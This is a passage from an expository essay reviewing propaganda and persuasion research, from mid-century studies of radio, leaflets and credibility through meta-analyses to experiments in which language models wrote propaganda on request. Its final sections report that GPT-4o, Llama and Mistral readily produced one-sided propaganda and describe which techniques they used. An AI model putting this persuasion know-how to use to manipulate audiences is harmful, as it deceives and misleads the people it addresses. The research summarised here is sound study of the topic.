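Merton also discussed the ethics of the broadcast, in a chapter that Schramm (1954) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. One official reason for selling bonds was to hold down inflation, but persuaders thought this too cold and difficult for a mass audience and preferred to talk about sacrifice. Merton objected to emotional appeals only when they crowded out the relevant information. He was especially critical of telling soldiers' parents that they could make sure their sons came home only by buying bonds. He also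 thought researchers should ask what a society loses when its members constantly hear effective half-truths. If Merton is right about pseudo-*Gemeinschaft*, one thing it loses is people's trust in one another.

His interviews are better evidence of how admirers saw Smith than of how many bonds she sold. The Treasury was running a national bond drive at the time, so some callers would probably have bought bonds without hearing her. Callers also only pledged to buy bonds. According to *Time*, people in the radio industry knew that too many pledges went unpaid, and the organisers of a later drive decided to make their radio appeals more impersonal.

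### Lazarsfeld and Merton's three conditions

In 1948 Merton and his Columbia colleague Paul Lazarsfeld tried to explain when propaganda in the mass media works, in an essay that Schramm (1960) reprinted in *Mass Communications*. They began by warning that researchers had very little firm knowledge of the subject. Researchers could use audience figures to see how long people listened to the radio, but not how it affected them. Lazarsfeld and Merton tentatively argued that propaganda works only if it meets at least one of three conditions.

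Lazarsfeld and Merton called one condition monopolization, meaning that little or nothing in the media opposes the message. The Nazis had a monopoly because they shut their opponents out of the media. The American government came close to one during the war, when its efforts to keep up morale met almost no counterpropaganda. Smith had a smaller monopoly, because none of her rivals for advertisers' money systematically questioned what she said. As a result, millions of women could picture an unmarried star with a six-figure income as a hard-working mother who knew how to run a home on $1,500 a year. In an election, by contrast, each party's propaganda largely cancels out the other's. Lazarsfeld and Merton thought that if both parties stopped campaigning in the media, the vote would probably be much the same.

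Canalization means directing an attitude or habit that people already have. People who already brush their teeth do not much care which brand of toothbrush they use, so an advertiser can get them to switch brands quite easily. Campaigns that instead tried to persuade people to give up a deep racial prejudice seemed to have had little success. Lazarsfeld and Merton therefore considered it a dangerous mistake to infer the power of propaganda from the success of advertising. Canalization resembles Aristotle's advice to start from what listeners believe, but it also applies to habits.

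The remaining condition, supplementation, means adding face-to-face contact to mass media, and Lazarsfeld and Merton's example was Coughlin. The Lees had looked for his methods in his speeches, but Lazarsfeld and Merton attributed his apparent success mainly to local organisations whose members listened to him together and then discussed what he had said, with newspapers and pamphlets to support them. The Soviet Union used the same combination on a far larger scale, and by 1933 it had 55,000 reading rooms and clubs where local party enthusiasts could discuss the news with readers.

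They gave several reasons why the combination works. Members of a group confirm one another's impressions. A local organiser only has to get people to the radio, not explain the doctrine. A movement on national radio looks important, which makes its local branch look important too. The media can give almost anyone authority in this way, even someone with no expertise, because audiences assume that a person who gets public attention must deserve it.

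The three conditions are plausible, but Lazarsfeld and Merton illustrated them mostly with campaigns that had already succeeded or failed, and such cases usually have several explanations. They themselves point out that the Nazis had organised violence, rewards for conformity and local centres of indoctrination as well as a media monopoly. Lazarsfeld was also long attached to the point about personal contact. Pooley (2023), in *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge*, traces how he applied it to very different causes from the late 1930s to the early 1950s, beginning with the promotion of educational radio. The point may still be right, but his attachment to it is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

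### Why leaflets did not break German army units

The Allies dropped millions of leaflets a week on German troops in the last year of the Second World War. Many publicists and propaganda specialists had expected such campaigns to be very effective, because they believed that leaflets had helped defeat the German army in 1918. Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, two American sociologists, used interrogations and surveys of German prisoners to find out what effect the leaflets had.

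In Normandy, up to 90% of German prisoners said they had read Allied leaflets, yet German morale there was very high and resistance was stiff. Shils and Janowitz also describe a study of 150 prisoners captured in October 1944 after fighting stubbornly. Of the 150, 65% had seen Allied leaflets, and most of those men said they believed them. About forty explained what they meant. Five said the leaflets had helped them or their comrades to surrender, seven had believed the appeals but felt powerless to act on them, and eight thought a decent soldier would never desert. The largest group, 22 men, said events had proved the leaflets right but implied that this had mattered little in battle.

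Those answers separate believing a message from acting on it more clearly than most evidence on propaganda does. Shils and Janowitz attributed the gap to the soldier's primary group, the small circle of comrades and junior officers he lived with. As long as the group held together, it gave him company, protection and self-respect, and he fought for it whatever his politics. They wrote that Nazi convictions had sustained the army "only to a very slight extent" (quoted in Library of Social Science, *Great Authors on World War II*, 2016).

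Prisoners' memories of the leaflets fit this account. In surveys between December 1944 and February 1945, between 59% and 76% of those who remembered any theme recalled promises of good treatment and advice on staying alive. No more than 8% recalled attacks on German leaders. The most effective leaflet for conveying the promise was a "safe conduct pass" written in official language and signed by General Eisenhower. When the Allies left his signature off in one sector, soldiers doubted that the pass was genuine. The appeal to authority was sound, because Eisenhower could order his troops to accept a surrender.

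Propaganda worked better once a unit had fallen apart. Loudspeaker teams told isolated soldiers exactly how to surrender, and one American armoured division credited its team with more than 500 prisoners in four days. But men who are cut off and outgunned have good reasons to surrender anyway. Shils and Janowitz therefore say that the broadcasts helped soldiers who already wanted to surrender do so safely. They also thought that long exposure to leaflets made a difference at this stage, because a soldier whose group had collapsed began to take notice of strategic news he had ignored before.

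Shils and Janowitz admitted that their studies "left much to be desired from the standpoint of scientific rigor". Prisoners may tell their captors what they think the captors want to hear, and they may remember leaflets that did not influence them. Fear may also explain some of the soldiers' inaction, since the Nazis threatened to punish deserters' families. Politics also mattered more than the thesis alone suggests. In nearly every monthly survey from the Normandy landings to January 1945, more than 60% of prisoners expressed confidence in Hitler, and Shils and Janowitz thought that this devotion had helped prolong the war. The historian Omer Bartov later argued that casualties on the Eastern Front destroyed primary groups so quickly that these groups could not have held the army together, and he gave ideology a much larger role. The evidence that leaflets failed against intact units in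 the West is therefore stronger than the evidence about why soldiers everywhere kept fighting.

### Personal influence

Civilians have primary groups as well. During the 1940 presidential election, Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, and found few who had switched sides because of the campaign in the media. People who changed their minds often mentioned a conversation. The researchers suggested a "two-step flow" of communication, in which ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely, and from them to people who follow it less.

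Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz tested the idea further in *Personal Influence* (1955), using interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. Interviewers asked what had led the women to change their minds about household goods, fashion, films and public affairs, and tried to trace the people the women named. Opinion leaders were scattered through the town, and each was influential only on particular subjects. A mother with a large family might influence what her neighbours bought, while young unmarried women were more likely to be asked about films. An opinion leader was therefore usually much like the person she influenced.

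Schramm wrote that the book had dramatised a fact researchers were coming to accept, that the "mass" audience of lonely individuals facing the media had never existed. Friends can hinder a propagandist by talking someone out of a message, as a platoon could make a leaflet irrelevant, or help by passing it on, since people trust friends more than strangers.

The Decatur interviews also have weaknesses. People remember a conversation with a neighbour more easily than the tenth repetition of an advertisement, so they may overestimate the neighbour's influence. Friends also tend to be alike, and two women who read the same magazine may change their minds together without either influencing the other. Choosing a film is also not much like deciding whether to support a war. The sociologist Todd Gitlin objected in 1978 that research of this kind looked for short-term changes of mind, and so could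 not detect an influence that kept people's opinions the same for years.

### Ellul on propaganda as a surrounding

Jacques Ellul had already built a theory around that slower influence in *Propagandes* (1962). He argued that effective propaganda has to be continuous and total, using the press, radio, films, posters and meetings together so that people never get a chance to step back and reflect. In his view, a single article or speech hardly counts as propaganda. The process begins with what he called "pre-propaganda", which teaches people myths and habits of response long before anyone asks them to do something. A campaign can then use these myths and habits to get people to act. Once people have acted, they need reasons to think they were right, and more propaganda supplies those reasons.

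Ellul also described a "sociological propaganda" in which films, advertising and schools spread a society's way of life without anyone having to plan it. He thought educated people were especially vulnerable to propaganda because they take in a great deal of second-hand information, feel obliged to have an opinion on everything and believe they can judge for themselves. He also insisted that people partly want propaganda, since it makes a confusing world intelligible. Merton's listeners, who were looking for someone to believe in, fit that description fairly well.

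Ellul's theory of propaganda as a surrounding is very hard to test. To measure the effect of a surrounding, a researcher needs similar people who live outside it, and by Ellul's account a modern society has hardly any. He rejected laboratory experiments because they remove people from the conditions in which propaganda works. That is a fair criticism of a ten-minute experiment, but it also shields his theory from contrary evidence. The theory can explain a campaign that changes opinions as well as one that doesn't, since propaganda may have been holding those opinions in place. Some parts of the theory are easier to check, such as whether repeating a message makes it more effective. Ellul's larger claims are better treated as reasons to study long periods than as established findings.

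Still, researchers working with very different materials reached a similar view. Listeners paid attention to Smith because they had trusted her for years, and Coughlin's followers talked his speeches over in groups. Many soldiers read and believed a promise of safe conduct, but it had little effect until their units broke up. The wording of a message mattered, as the missing signature showed, but how much it mattered depended on trust, the people around the reader and how often the message came.

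These methods could rarely show how much each of those things contributed. Smith's listeners heard a particular script from a woman they admired, repeated for a day, during a war in which many of them had relatives serving. To learn what the script added, Merton would have had to give it to an unknown speaker, or broadcast it in some cities but not in similar ones. He could only ask people afterwards why they had phoned, and they may not have known.

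## Experiments on the three appeals with human-written messages

A few years after Merton's study, two Yale psychologists gave people identical articles attributed to different sources, a comparison Merton could not make. Researchers have since varied the source, emotion and arguments of messages in hundreds of experiments, and have averaged many of the results in meta-analyses.

Because studies use different scales, a meta-analysis first converts their results to a common unit. One such unit is *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread:

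*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a *d* of 0.2 is a difference of 5 points. Other researchers report a correlation, *r*, which is about half of *d* for small effects.

### Trusted and distrusted sources

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale four short articles on current topics. All the students read about the same topics, but the source named at the end of each article varied. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* as its source. In an earlier survey, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

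The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The table shows the percentage who moved towards an article's position immediately after reading, minus the percentage who moved away.

| Topic | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of antihistamine drugs | 22.6 | 13.3 |
| Atomic submarines | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| Steel shortage | 22.9 | −3.8 |
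| Future of cinemas | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| All topics | 23.0 | 6.6 |

Students scored about the same on a factual quiz whichever source was named, so they had learned the content of the articles they distrusted but were less willing to accept it. A gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine on the future of cinemas. That difference could easily be chance, since only about 30 students read each version and the main analysis included only 61 students.

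After four weeks, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Their net effect had fallen to about 12%, while that of the distrusted sources had risen to about 14%. Hovland and two colleagues had seen a similar delayed rise among American soldiers who watched an army propaganda film, and had named it the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people gradually stop connecting what they read with who wrote it. They need not forget the source completely. More than half of the students who had disagreed with a distrusted source could still name it when asked four weeks later.

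If the sleeper effect were strong, exposing a propagandist would protect readers for only a few weeks. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets on people who had a reason to distrust a message. Their agreement with the message rose over time by a *d* of 0.08, but agreement rose by the same amount among people who had read no message. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21. On average, the gap between trusted and distrusted messages narrowed mainly because the trusted ones lost some of their effect.

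They did find a real delayed rise, of about 0.25, when people had thought carefully about a message and learned only afterwards that they should distrust it. This is roughly what happens when someone finds an article convincing and then discovers that a foreign government paid for it. But the experimental groups were small, with a median of 27 people, and most participants were students.

A source's name may also have less effect than it did in 1951. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that recent studies report weaker effects of source cues than older ones. The paper suggests that users have grown more suspicious, but adds that better research methods could also have lowered the estimates. Those studies measured whether people found a post credible, which only partly determines whether it changes their opinion.

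### What Milgram's experiments say about authority

Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on authority at Yale in the early 1960s. A man in a laboratory coat told each volunteer to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The volunteers did not know that the shocks were fake. In one standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level, marked 450 volts.

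Milgram measured what his volunteers did under orders, so his result doesn't prove that authority can make anyone believe anything, as people often claim. Many of the volunteers sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter while they pressed the switches, so their obedience is poor evidence that he had changed their minds. Someone reading a leaflet is also under less pressure, since nobody is standing over them and they can put it down.

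Two of Milgram's variations are more relevant to persuasion at a distance. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers obeyed to the end, and some gave weaker shocks than he had asked for while assuring him that they were following instructions. When two experimenters in the same room disagreed about whether to go on, nobody reached the highest level. The second variation bears on Walton's question of whether other experts agree, since open disagreement between authorities removed most of their power. Experiments like Hovland and Weiss's are much better evidence of how much an expert's name adds to an article's persuasiveness, which neither variation measured.

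### Fear and a remedy

Most experiments on fear come from health campaigns, where practitioners still argue about whether frightening people does any good. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, people who saw a more frightening message ended up closer to its position than the comparison group did, with a *d* of 0.29. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 61% of the frightened group would be above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

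The effect of a frightening message was about twice as large when the message also told people that they could do something about the danger, or that doing it would work (0.43, against 0.21 without such a statement). The effect was also larger for actions people need to take only once, such as getting vaccinated, than for those they must repeat. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones.

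An experiment from 1965 shows why a remedy matters. Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The frightening booklets had more effect on what students said about vaccination. But only 3% of students went for the injection without specific instructions, compared with 28% of those whose booklet included a map to the campus clinic and asked them to plan a time to go. This fits Aristotle's view that fear requires some hope.

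Researchers disagree about how necessary the remedy is. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that fear appeals work without one, though less well, and that nobody has identified circumstances in which they backfire. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, counted only the six experiments that varied the threat and the remedy independently and measured people's later behaviour. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when the message also offered an effective remedy that people felt able to use.

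Six studies are very few, but they measured behaviour, the outcome that matters most to health campaigns. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies it covers measured behaviour, and that study found that a frightening flipchart produced no more tetanus vaccinations than a plain one. It seems that fear often changes people's stated attitudes and intentions, but changes their behaviour mainly when the next step is easy.

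Only 71 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples included a measure of how frightened people felt. Describing a danger also informs people about it, so some of the effect may come from what they learned rather than from fear.

### Stories and statistics

Stories stir emotion too, and they can change beliefs without stating an argument. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had students read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Students who became more absorbed in the story agreed more with beliefs it implied, for instance that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. However, Green and Brock mostly measured absorption rather than controlled it, so the most absorbed readers may have differed from the rest in other ways.

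O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, each covering one choice that writers of persuasive messages face, such as whether to tell a story. Stories were slightly more persuasive than messages in other forms, with an average *r* of 0.07. When stories and statistics were compared as evidence for the same claim, statistics were more persuasive by 0.04, a difference that chance could easily produce. The common advice that people respond to stories and ignore numbers therefore has little support as a general rule.

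A statistic and a story can differ greatly in how well they support a claim. A count of floods over a century is much better evidence of how often a river floods than one family's story, however moving. The experiments measured only which form readers found more persuasive.

### Evidence and objections

In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, giving people more evidence helped more than most choices of style, with an average *r* of 0.23. Strong arguments beat weak ones by 0.19. Stating the conclusion openly also helped, though some persuaders prefer to let the audience work it out. In *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), O'Keefe reports that this advantage held for both educated and less educated audiences, and for people who opposed the speaker as well as those who agreed. Aristotle's advice to leave out what everyone knows applies to premises, and these results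 don't support extending it to the conclusion.

Near the end of the Second World War, American army researchers tested whether mentioning the other side makes a message more persuasive. They played soldiers one of two radio programmes arguing that the war against Japan would be long. One gave only the reasons for expecting a long war, while the other also discussed reasons for expecting a short one. The two programmes were equally persuasive overall, but the two-sided one worked better on men who had at first expected a short war, and the one-sided one worked better on those who already expected a long one.

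In later experiments, messages that raised objections were also, on average, about as persuasive as one-sided messages. But a 1999 meta-analysis by O'Keefe found that they were slightly more persuasive when they answered the objections and slightly less persuasive when they only mentioned them. Answering an objection in advance can also help people resist it later, which is the idea behind the defence called inoculation.

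These results are mildly encouraging for honest persuaders. Theorists of argument recommend citing evidence, stating a conclusion openly and answering objections, and on average none of these makes a message less persuasive. Unfortunately, a dishonest writer can do all three with invented evidence.

### Careful thought and shortcuts

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, is a theory of when arguments matter more than the person who makes them. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about a message's arguments. People who are able and motivated to do this judge the arguments on their merits, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion. People who are tired, distracted or uninterested take the peripheral route, relying on cues that are easier to judge, such as an expert's title.

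In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might make everyone pass a final examination in their main subject. Some students heard that the change might come the following year and affect them, while others heard it was ten years away. The researchers also varied the quality of the arguments and attributed the proposal either to a national commission on higher education or to a class at a local high school. Students who would be affected responded mainly to the arguments, while the source mattered more for the others.

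Chaiken (1980) proposed a similar theory in which people either study a message in detail or apply simple rules, such as "experts can usually be trusted." In later versions, people can do both at once. Both theories also imply that opinions last longer when people have thought about the reasons for them, which fits Kumkale and Albarracín's results on the sleeper effect.

The routes do not correspond neatly to reason, emotion and authority. Petty and Cacioppo showed in 1984 that an argument can also serve as a cue. Students with little at stake agreed more with a proposal when it had nine arguments instead of three, even if the arguments were weak. Extra weak arguments did not increase agreement among students with more at stake. So a long list of facts may persuade people who never examine them.

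Critics complain that the elaboration likelihood model can explain almost any result. In the model, an expert's name can be a shortcut for inattentive readers or a piece of evidence for attentive ones. It can also make readers pay closer attention, or bias how they interpret an argument. Suppose Dr Lind endorses a leaflet. If her endorsement makes the leaflet more persuasive, a researcher could say that readers used her name as a shortcut. If it makes the leaflet less persuasive, the researcher could say that it led readers to look more closely and notice the weak arguments. If it makes no difference, the researcher could say that readers were concentrating on the arguments all along.

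Defenders reply that the model does restrict these possibilities. A name should work as a shortcut when people are thinking very little, affect how much they think when they are thinking a moderate amount, and serve as evidence or bias their thinking when they are thinking hard. This reply is fair if researchers establish how hard people are thinking before they look at the results, but much weaker if they infer it afterwards from the pattern they are trying to explain.

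A related problem is how researchers choose "strong" arguments. They usually ask a separate group to think about a set of arguments and keep those that produce the most favourable thoughts, so it is not very surprising that these arguments persuade people who think carefully. The procedure doesn't identify what makes an argument strong or test whether it is sound. The model's distinction between the two routes is still useful for describing how people read, but it is less useful for predicting which message will work. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tried to increase elaboration by having people interact with a language model, but this added little to the effect of a single generic message.

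### Averages that hide reversals

Suppose five towns each test two leaflets arguing for a flood wall, one built around a family's story and one that makes the same case plainly. In each town, researchers subtract average support among readers of the plain leaflet from average support among readers of the story leaflet.

| Town | Advantage of the story (points) |
|---|---|
| A | +9 |
| B | +6 |
| C | +4 |
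| D | −3 |
| E | −6 |
| Average | +2 |

The story does better on average, but a campaigner in town E who chose it for that reason would lose 6 points. Adding more towns would not necessarily help. If 500 towns showed the same pattern, researchers could be almost certain that the story's average advantage was close to 2 points, but the plain leaflet would still do better in two towns out of five.

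A 95% confidence interval shows where the true average probably lies, while a 95% prediction interval shows where the result of the next similar study will probably fall. The prediction interval stays wide if results really differ from one study to the next. Most reviews of persuasion had reported only the average and its confidence interval. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated prediction intervals for all 30 choices, using 1,149 studies with about 280,000 participants. Some of their results are below.

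| Choice | Average advantage (*r*) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence over less | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Presenting the remedy as more effective | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.50 |
| Strong arguments over weak | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| Strong threat over weak | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Naming the source of information | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.25 |
| Story over other forms | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
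| Statistics over a story, as evidence | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| Both sides over one side | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |

For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values. If the effects of using a story follow a bell curve with the average and spread in the table, a story will do worse than the alternative in about one case in five. The interval for threats is so wide that a stronger threat could easily be a serious mistake in a particular campaign, even though its average effect is positive. This variation also limits Tannenbaum and colleagues' conclusion about backfiring, because the average effect can be positive in nearly every category of fear appeal while some individual messages in each category do harm.

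The two exceptions were giving more evidence and a sales technique called "disrupt-then-reframe". Typically, a seller using this technique states the price in an odd way, such as in pennies, and immediately adds that it is a bargain. The technique had the largest average *r*, 0.29, but that average comes from 14 studies of about 1,100 people. It is also designed to get people to agree to small requests, so it may not be much use for changing political opinions.

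For a typical choice among the 30, the average *r* was 0.10. O'Keefe and Hoeken also checked whether the techniques worked better for particular audiences or kinds of message. Even the most favourable single condition usually raised the average *r* by only about 0.06. Half of the 30 choices had too few studies for this check, and the conditions were fairly crude ones that earlier reviewers could easily code, so subtler conditions might predict more.

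The review compares one version of a message with another, so it does not show that persuasion itself is weak. Two leaflets could each move readers by 10 points, and the difference between them would be zero. The averages may also be too high, because studies that find a difference are more likely to be published. Many of the studies were too small to measure such effects well. The median study had 161 participants, but a study needs about 780 for an 80% chance of detecting an *r* of 0.10.

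Most of these experiments also used only one example of each kind of message, which makes it hard to tell whether an effect came from the technique or the particular text. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022) avoided this by using 336 arguments. They argued each side of 12 British policy issues with each of 14 rhetorical elements, such as appeals to authority, moral appeals and personal attacks. People in Britain read the arguments in pairs and chose the more persuasive one.

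Appeals to authority were among the strongest arguments on average. Personal attacks were among the weakest, as were arguments that relied on metaphor and imagery. But strength varied much more within each type than between types, and some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments of all. Whether a text cites an expert is therefore only a weak predictor of whether it will persuade.

People may judge an argument persuasive without being persuaded by it, so Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment. They found that people's ratings strongly predicted how far the arguments changed other people's opinions. A campaign that can afford to test its messages could therefore write many versions, ask a sample of readers to compare them and keep the best, without needing a theory of why it works.

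### Political campaigns outside the laboratory

People in these experiments received a message and usually gave their opinion soon afterwards. In a field experiment, a real campaign visits, telephones or writes to randomly chosen voters, and researchers later compare them with voters it did not contact. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 40 such experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on whom Americans vote for in a general election was zero.

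They found two exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to find voters who might care. Contact long before election day also had an effect if researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before people voted. Persuasion worked better in party primaries and referendums, where voters cannot simply follow their usual party.

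These results fit Lazarsfeld and Merton's claim that rival parties' propaganda largely cancels out, but they do not prove it. The experiments measured what one more visit or letter adds to everything voters already know and hear, not the effect of a whole campaign or of a message that nobody answers. Druckman points out that researchers have rarely studied competing persuaders, although much of politics involves such competition. A propagandist writing about an obscure foreign dispute, where readers have few opinions and hear no reply, may have an easier task than a presidential candidate.

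Experiments with political advertisements find small effects, whereas Kalla and Broockman found none. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements on about 34,000 people in weekly experiments. An advertisement changed people's rating of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Effects varied little between attack and positive advertisements, or between Democrats and Republicans.

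Coppock and his colleagues tested professional advertisements about two very famous candidates and measured the effects in the same way each week. The 1,149 studies that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed covered everything from vaccination to charity appeals, so their results had much more room to vary. This difference may explain why Coppock's results were consistent while O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction intervals were wide. Both bodies of evidence count against the idea that some well-known type of message reliably has a large effect.

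In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues that the same pattern holds for political information more generally. He reanalysed many survey experiments and found that people who disagreed with a message usually moved towards it about as much as people who agreed. If average support for a policy is 30 among one party's voters and 70 among the other's, a good article might raise the figures to 34 and 74, leaving the gap at 40 points. In an earlier experiment with newspaper opinion pieces, Coppock and two colleagues found that about half of the immediate effect remained after ten days, and that it had not faded much further after a month.

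## Analyses of the text models write when told to persuade

Psychologists who test a frightening leaflet usually write or choose it themselves, so they know what it contains. Researchers who ask a language model for one have to check that the model wrote it as asked, and a study may involve thousands of texts. Computer scientists therefore label rhetorical techniques in some texts by hand and train programs to find them in the rest.

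### Marking propaganda techniques by hand

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents a widely used collection of 451 news articles in which hired professional annotators marked 18 propaganda techniques. About four-fifths of the articles came from outlets that a media-rating website considered propagandistic. In earlier trials, ordinary annotators had seldom recognised propaganda that matched their own beliefs.

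Even the professional annotators often disagreed. They worked in pairs, with both partners marking the same articles separately. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two pairs scored only 0.24 and 0.28. Partners rarely gave the same words different labels; more often, one of them had missed something. Each pair then discussed its markings with a third person, and they kept 53% of the passages that only one partner had marked. So a careful reader working alone misses many techniques and also marks many passages that colleagues would reject. The annotators agreed better with the final version, which they had helped to produce, scoring 0.39 to 0.74.

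Later lists differ in length and content. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) used 22 techniques for memes, two of which apply only to images. Annotators found smears in 263 memes when they considered only the text, and in 602 when they also considered the images, so an analysis of text alone can miss a lot. A 2023 list for news in several languages has 23 techniques. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) uses 48 strategies and has counterparts for 20 of those 23, though seven match only partly. Researchers therefore can't compare the total number of techniques in two studies unless both used the same list.

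Annotators still disagree when marking propaganda techniques. For *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), trained annotators marked 20 techniques in Indian news. Their markings scored 0.63 out of 1 for overlap on a test of 20 articles, which deliberately included ambiguous cases.

### Reason, emotion and authority in the lists

The table groups the 18 techniques roughly by the main appeal each one makes. The last column gives the total number of times Da San Martino and colleagues' annotators found the techniques in each group.

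| Main appeal | Techniques | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Loaded language, name-calling, exaggeration or minimisation, appeal to fear or prejudice, flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling), slogans | 5,281 |
| Authority or standing | Appeal to authority, bandwagon, casting doubt on someone's credibility, linking an idea to a hated group | 814 |
| Reason, usually unsound | Naming a single cause for a complex event, offering only two options, straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view), red herring (changing the subject), whataboutism (accusing the critic of hypocrisy) | 506 |
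| None of the three | Repetition, clichés that close off discussion, deliberate vagueness | 879 |

Some techniques could go under a different heading. Name-calling, for example, stirs up feeling but also attacks an opponent's standing. *Persuasion Index* (2026), which sorts 15 features of text under *logos*, *ethos* and *pathos*, puts all propaganda under *pathos*. That fits most of the instances in the table, but not propaganda that works through bad arguments.

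Emotional techniques make up about 70% of the instances, partly because of how annotators count. An instance of loaded language averages 24 characters and an appeal to authority 131, so an article can fit many more of the former. The list of techniques has no label for a sound argument. It also leaves out card-stacking, because an annotator would need outside information to know which facts a writer had omitted. A tobacco pamphlet that calmly cited only the favourable studies might receive no labels.

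The label for authority is also crude. It covers any claim that rests only on an expert's word, even though Walton would often consider such a claim reasonable. It would apply to Dr Lind's endorsement of the lorry ban whether she was real or invented.

### Propaganda on request

Jose and colleagues used this corpus to help train two kinds of detector. One classifies whole articles as propaganda or not, and the other checks each sentence for six propaganda techniques. The researchers then took the main claims of 1,000 real news articles, 553 of them propaganda and 447 not. Some of the claims were dull, such as that Bahrain was ready to welcome more Filipino workers. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral Small 3 to write articles from these claims, one set as one-sided, urgent propaganda and another as neutral reporting.

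The detector classed 99% of GPT-4o's propaganda articles as propaganda, 77% of Llama's and 99% of Mistral's. For the neutral articles, the figures were 0%, 14.4% and 24.5%. The instruction made a large difference, but either the detector was sometimes wrong, or Llama and Mistral sometimes wrote slanted articles when asked for neutral ones. Jose and colleagues treat these cases as the detector's mistakes, but the neutral Llama articles that it flagged did contain slightly more techniques than the others.

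Three experts checked 200 of Llama's articles without seeing the detector's labels. One read all 200 and the others read 100 each, and each agreed with the detector on at least 93% of the articles they read. The expert who read all 200 disagreed with it on 13, all of which the detector had labeled propaganda and the expert had not. This agreement supports the figure for Llama fairly well. The experts checked no articles by GPT-4o or Mistral, so the two figures of 99% depend on the detector working equally well on those models' prose.

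Jose and colleagues also compared the models' propaganda with propaganda written by people. They left out one technique, casting doubt, because the detector and the experts agreed too little about it. The table shows how often each model used the other five techniques compared with human writers.

| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | More | More | More |
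| Exaggeration or minimisation | More | More | More |
| Flag-waving | 3 times as often | More | More |
| Appeal to fear | 4 times as often | No clear difference | Twice as often |
| Name-calling | About the same | A third as often | About half as often |

All three models relied on charged and exaggerated language, while two of them insulted people less than human propagandists did. This may be partly because developers train models to avoid abusive language, but the study did not test that explanation.

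The large ratios for fear and flag-waving are less certain than they look, because the detector agreed only moderately with the experts on these two techniques (between 0.40 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect). It tends to mark phrases such as "our state" as flag-waving, even in a sentence about praying for earthquake victims. It also has trouble telling an appeal to fear from a factual report of a danger. If GPT-4o writes "our democracy" more often than human journalists do, some of its threefold lead may come from the detector marking such phrases as flag-waving.

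The human writers had also not received the models' instructions. The researchers had asked the models for urgency and one-sidedness, whereas writers for a propaganda website may hold back so that it looks like an ordinary newspaper. The comparison shows how these models responded to this particular request, and a request for subtle propaganda might have produced a very different mixture.

The versions tested date from mid-2024 to January 2025, so they are several generations behind the leading models of late 2026. The results also cover only models that complied, because several others refused the same request.

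### Making a text more or less persuasive

A request that doesn't mention propaganda can also change a text's rhetoric. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) asked models to rewrite short texts to sound more or less persuasive. The originals included clickbait, news containing propaganda techniques, election debates and appeals for charity.

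Three people compared each of 2,697 originals with its rewrite, and said whether the more persuasive version was marginally, moderately or heavily so. These answers count as 1, 2 and 3, with a plus sign if the original was more persuasive and a minus sign if the rewrite was. A pair's score is the average:

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃) / 3

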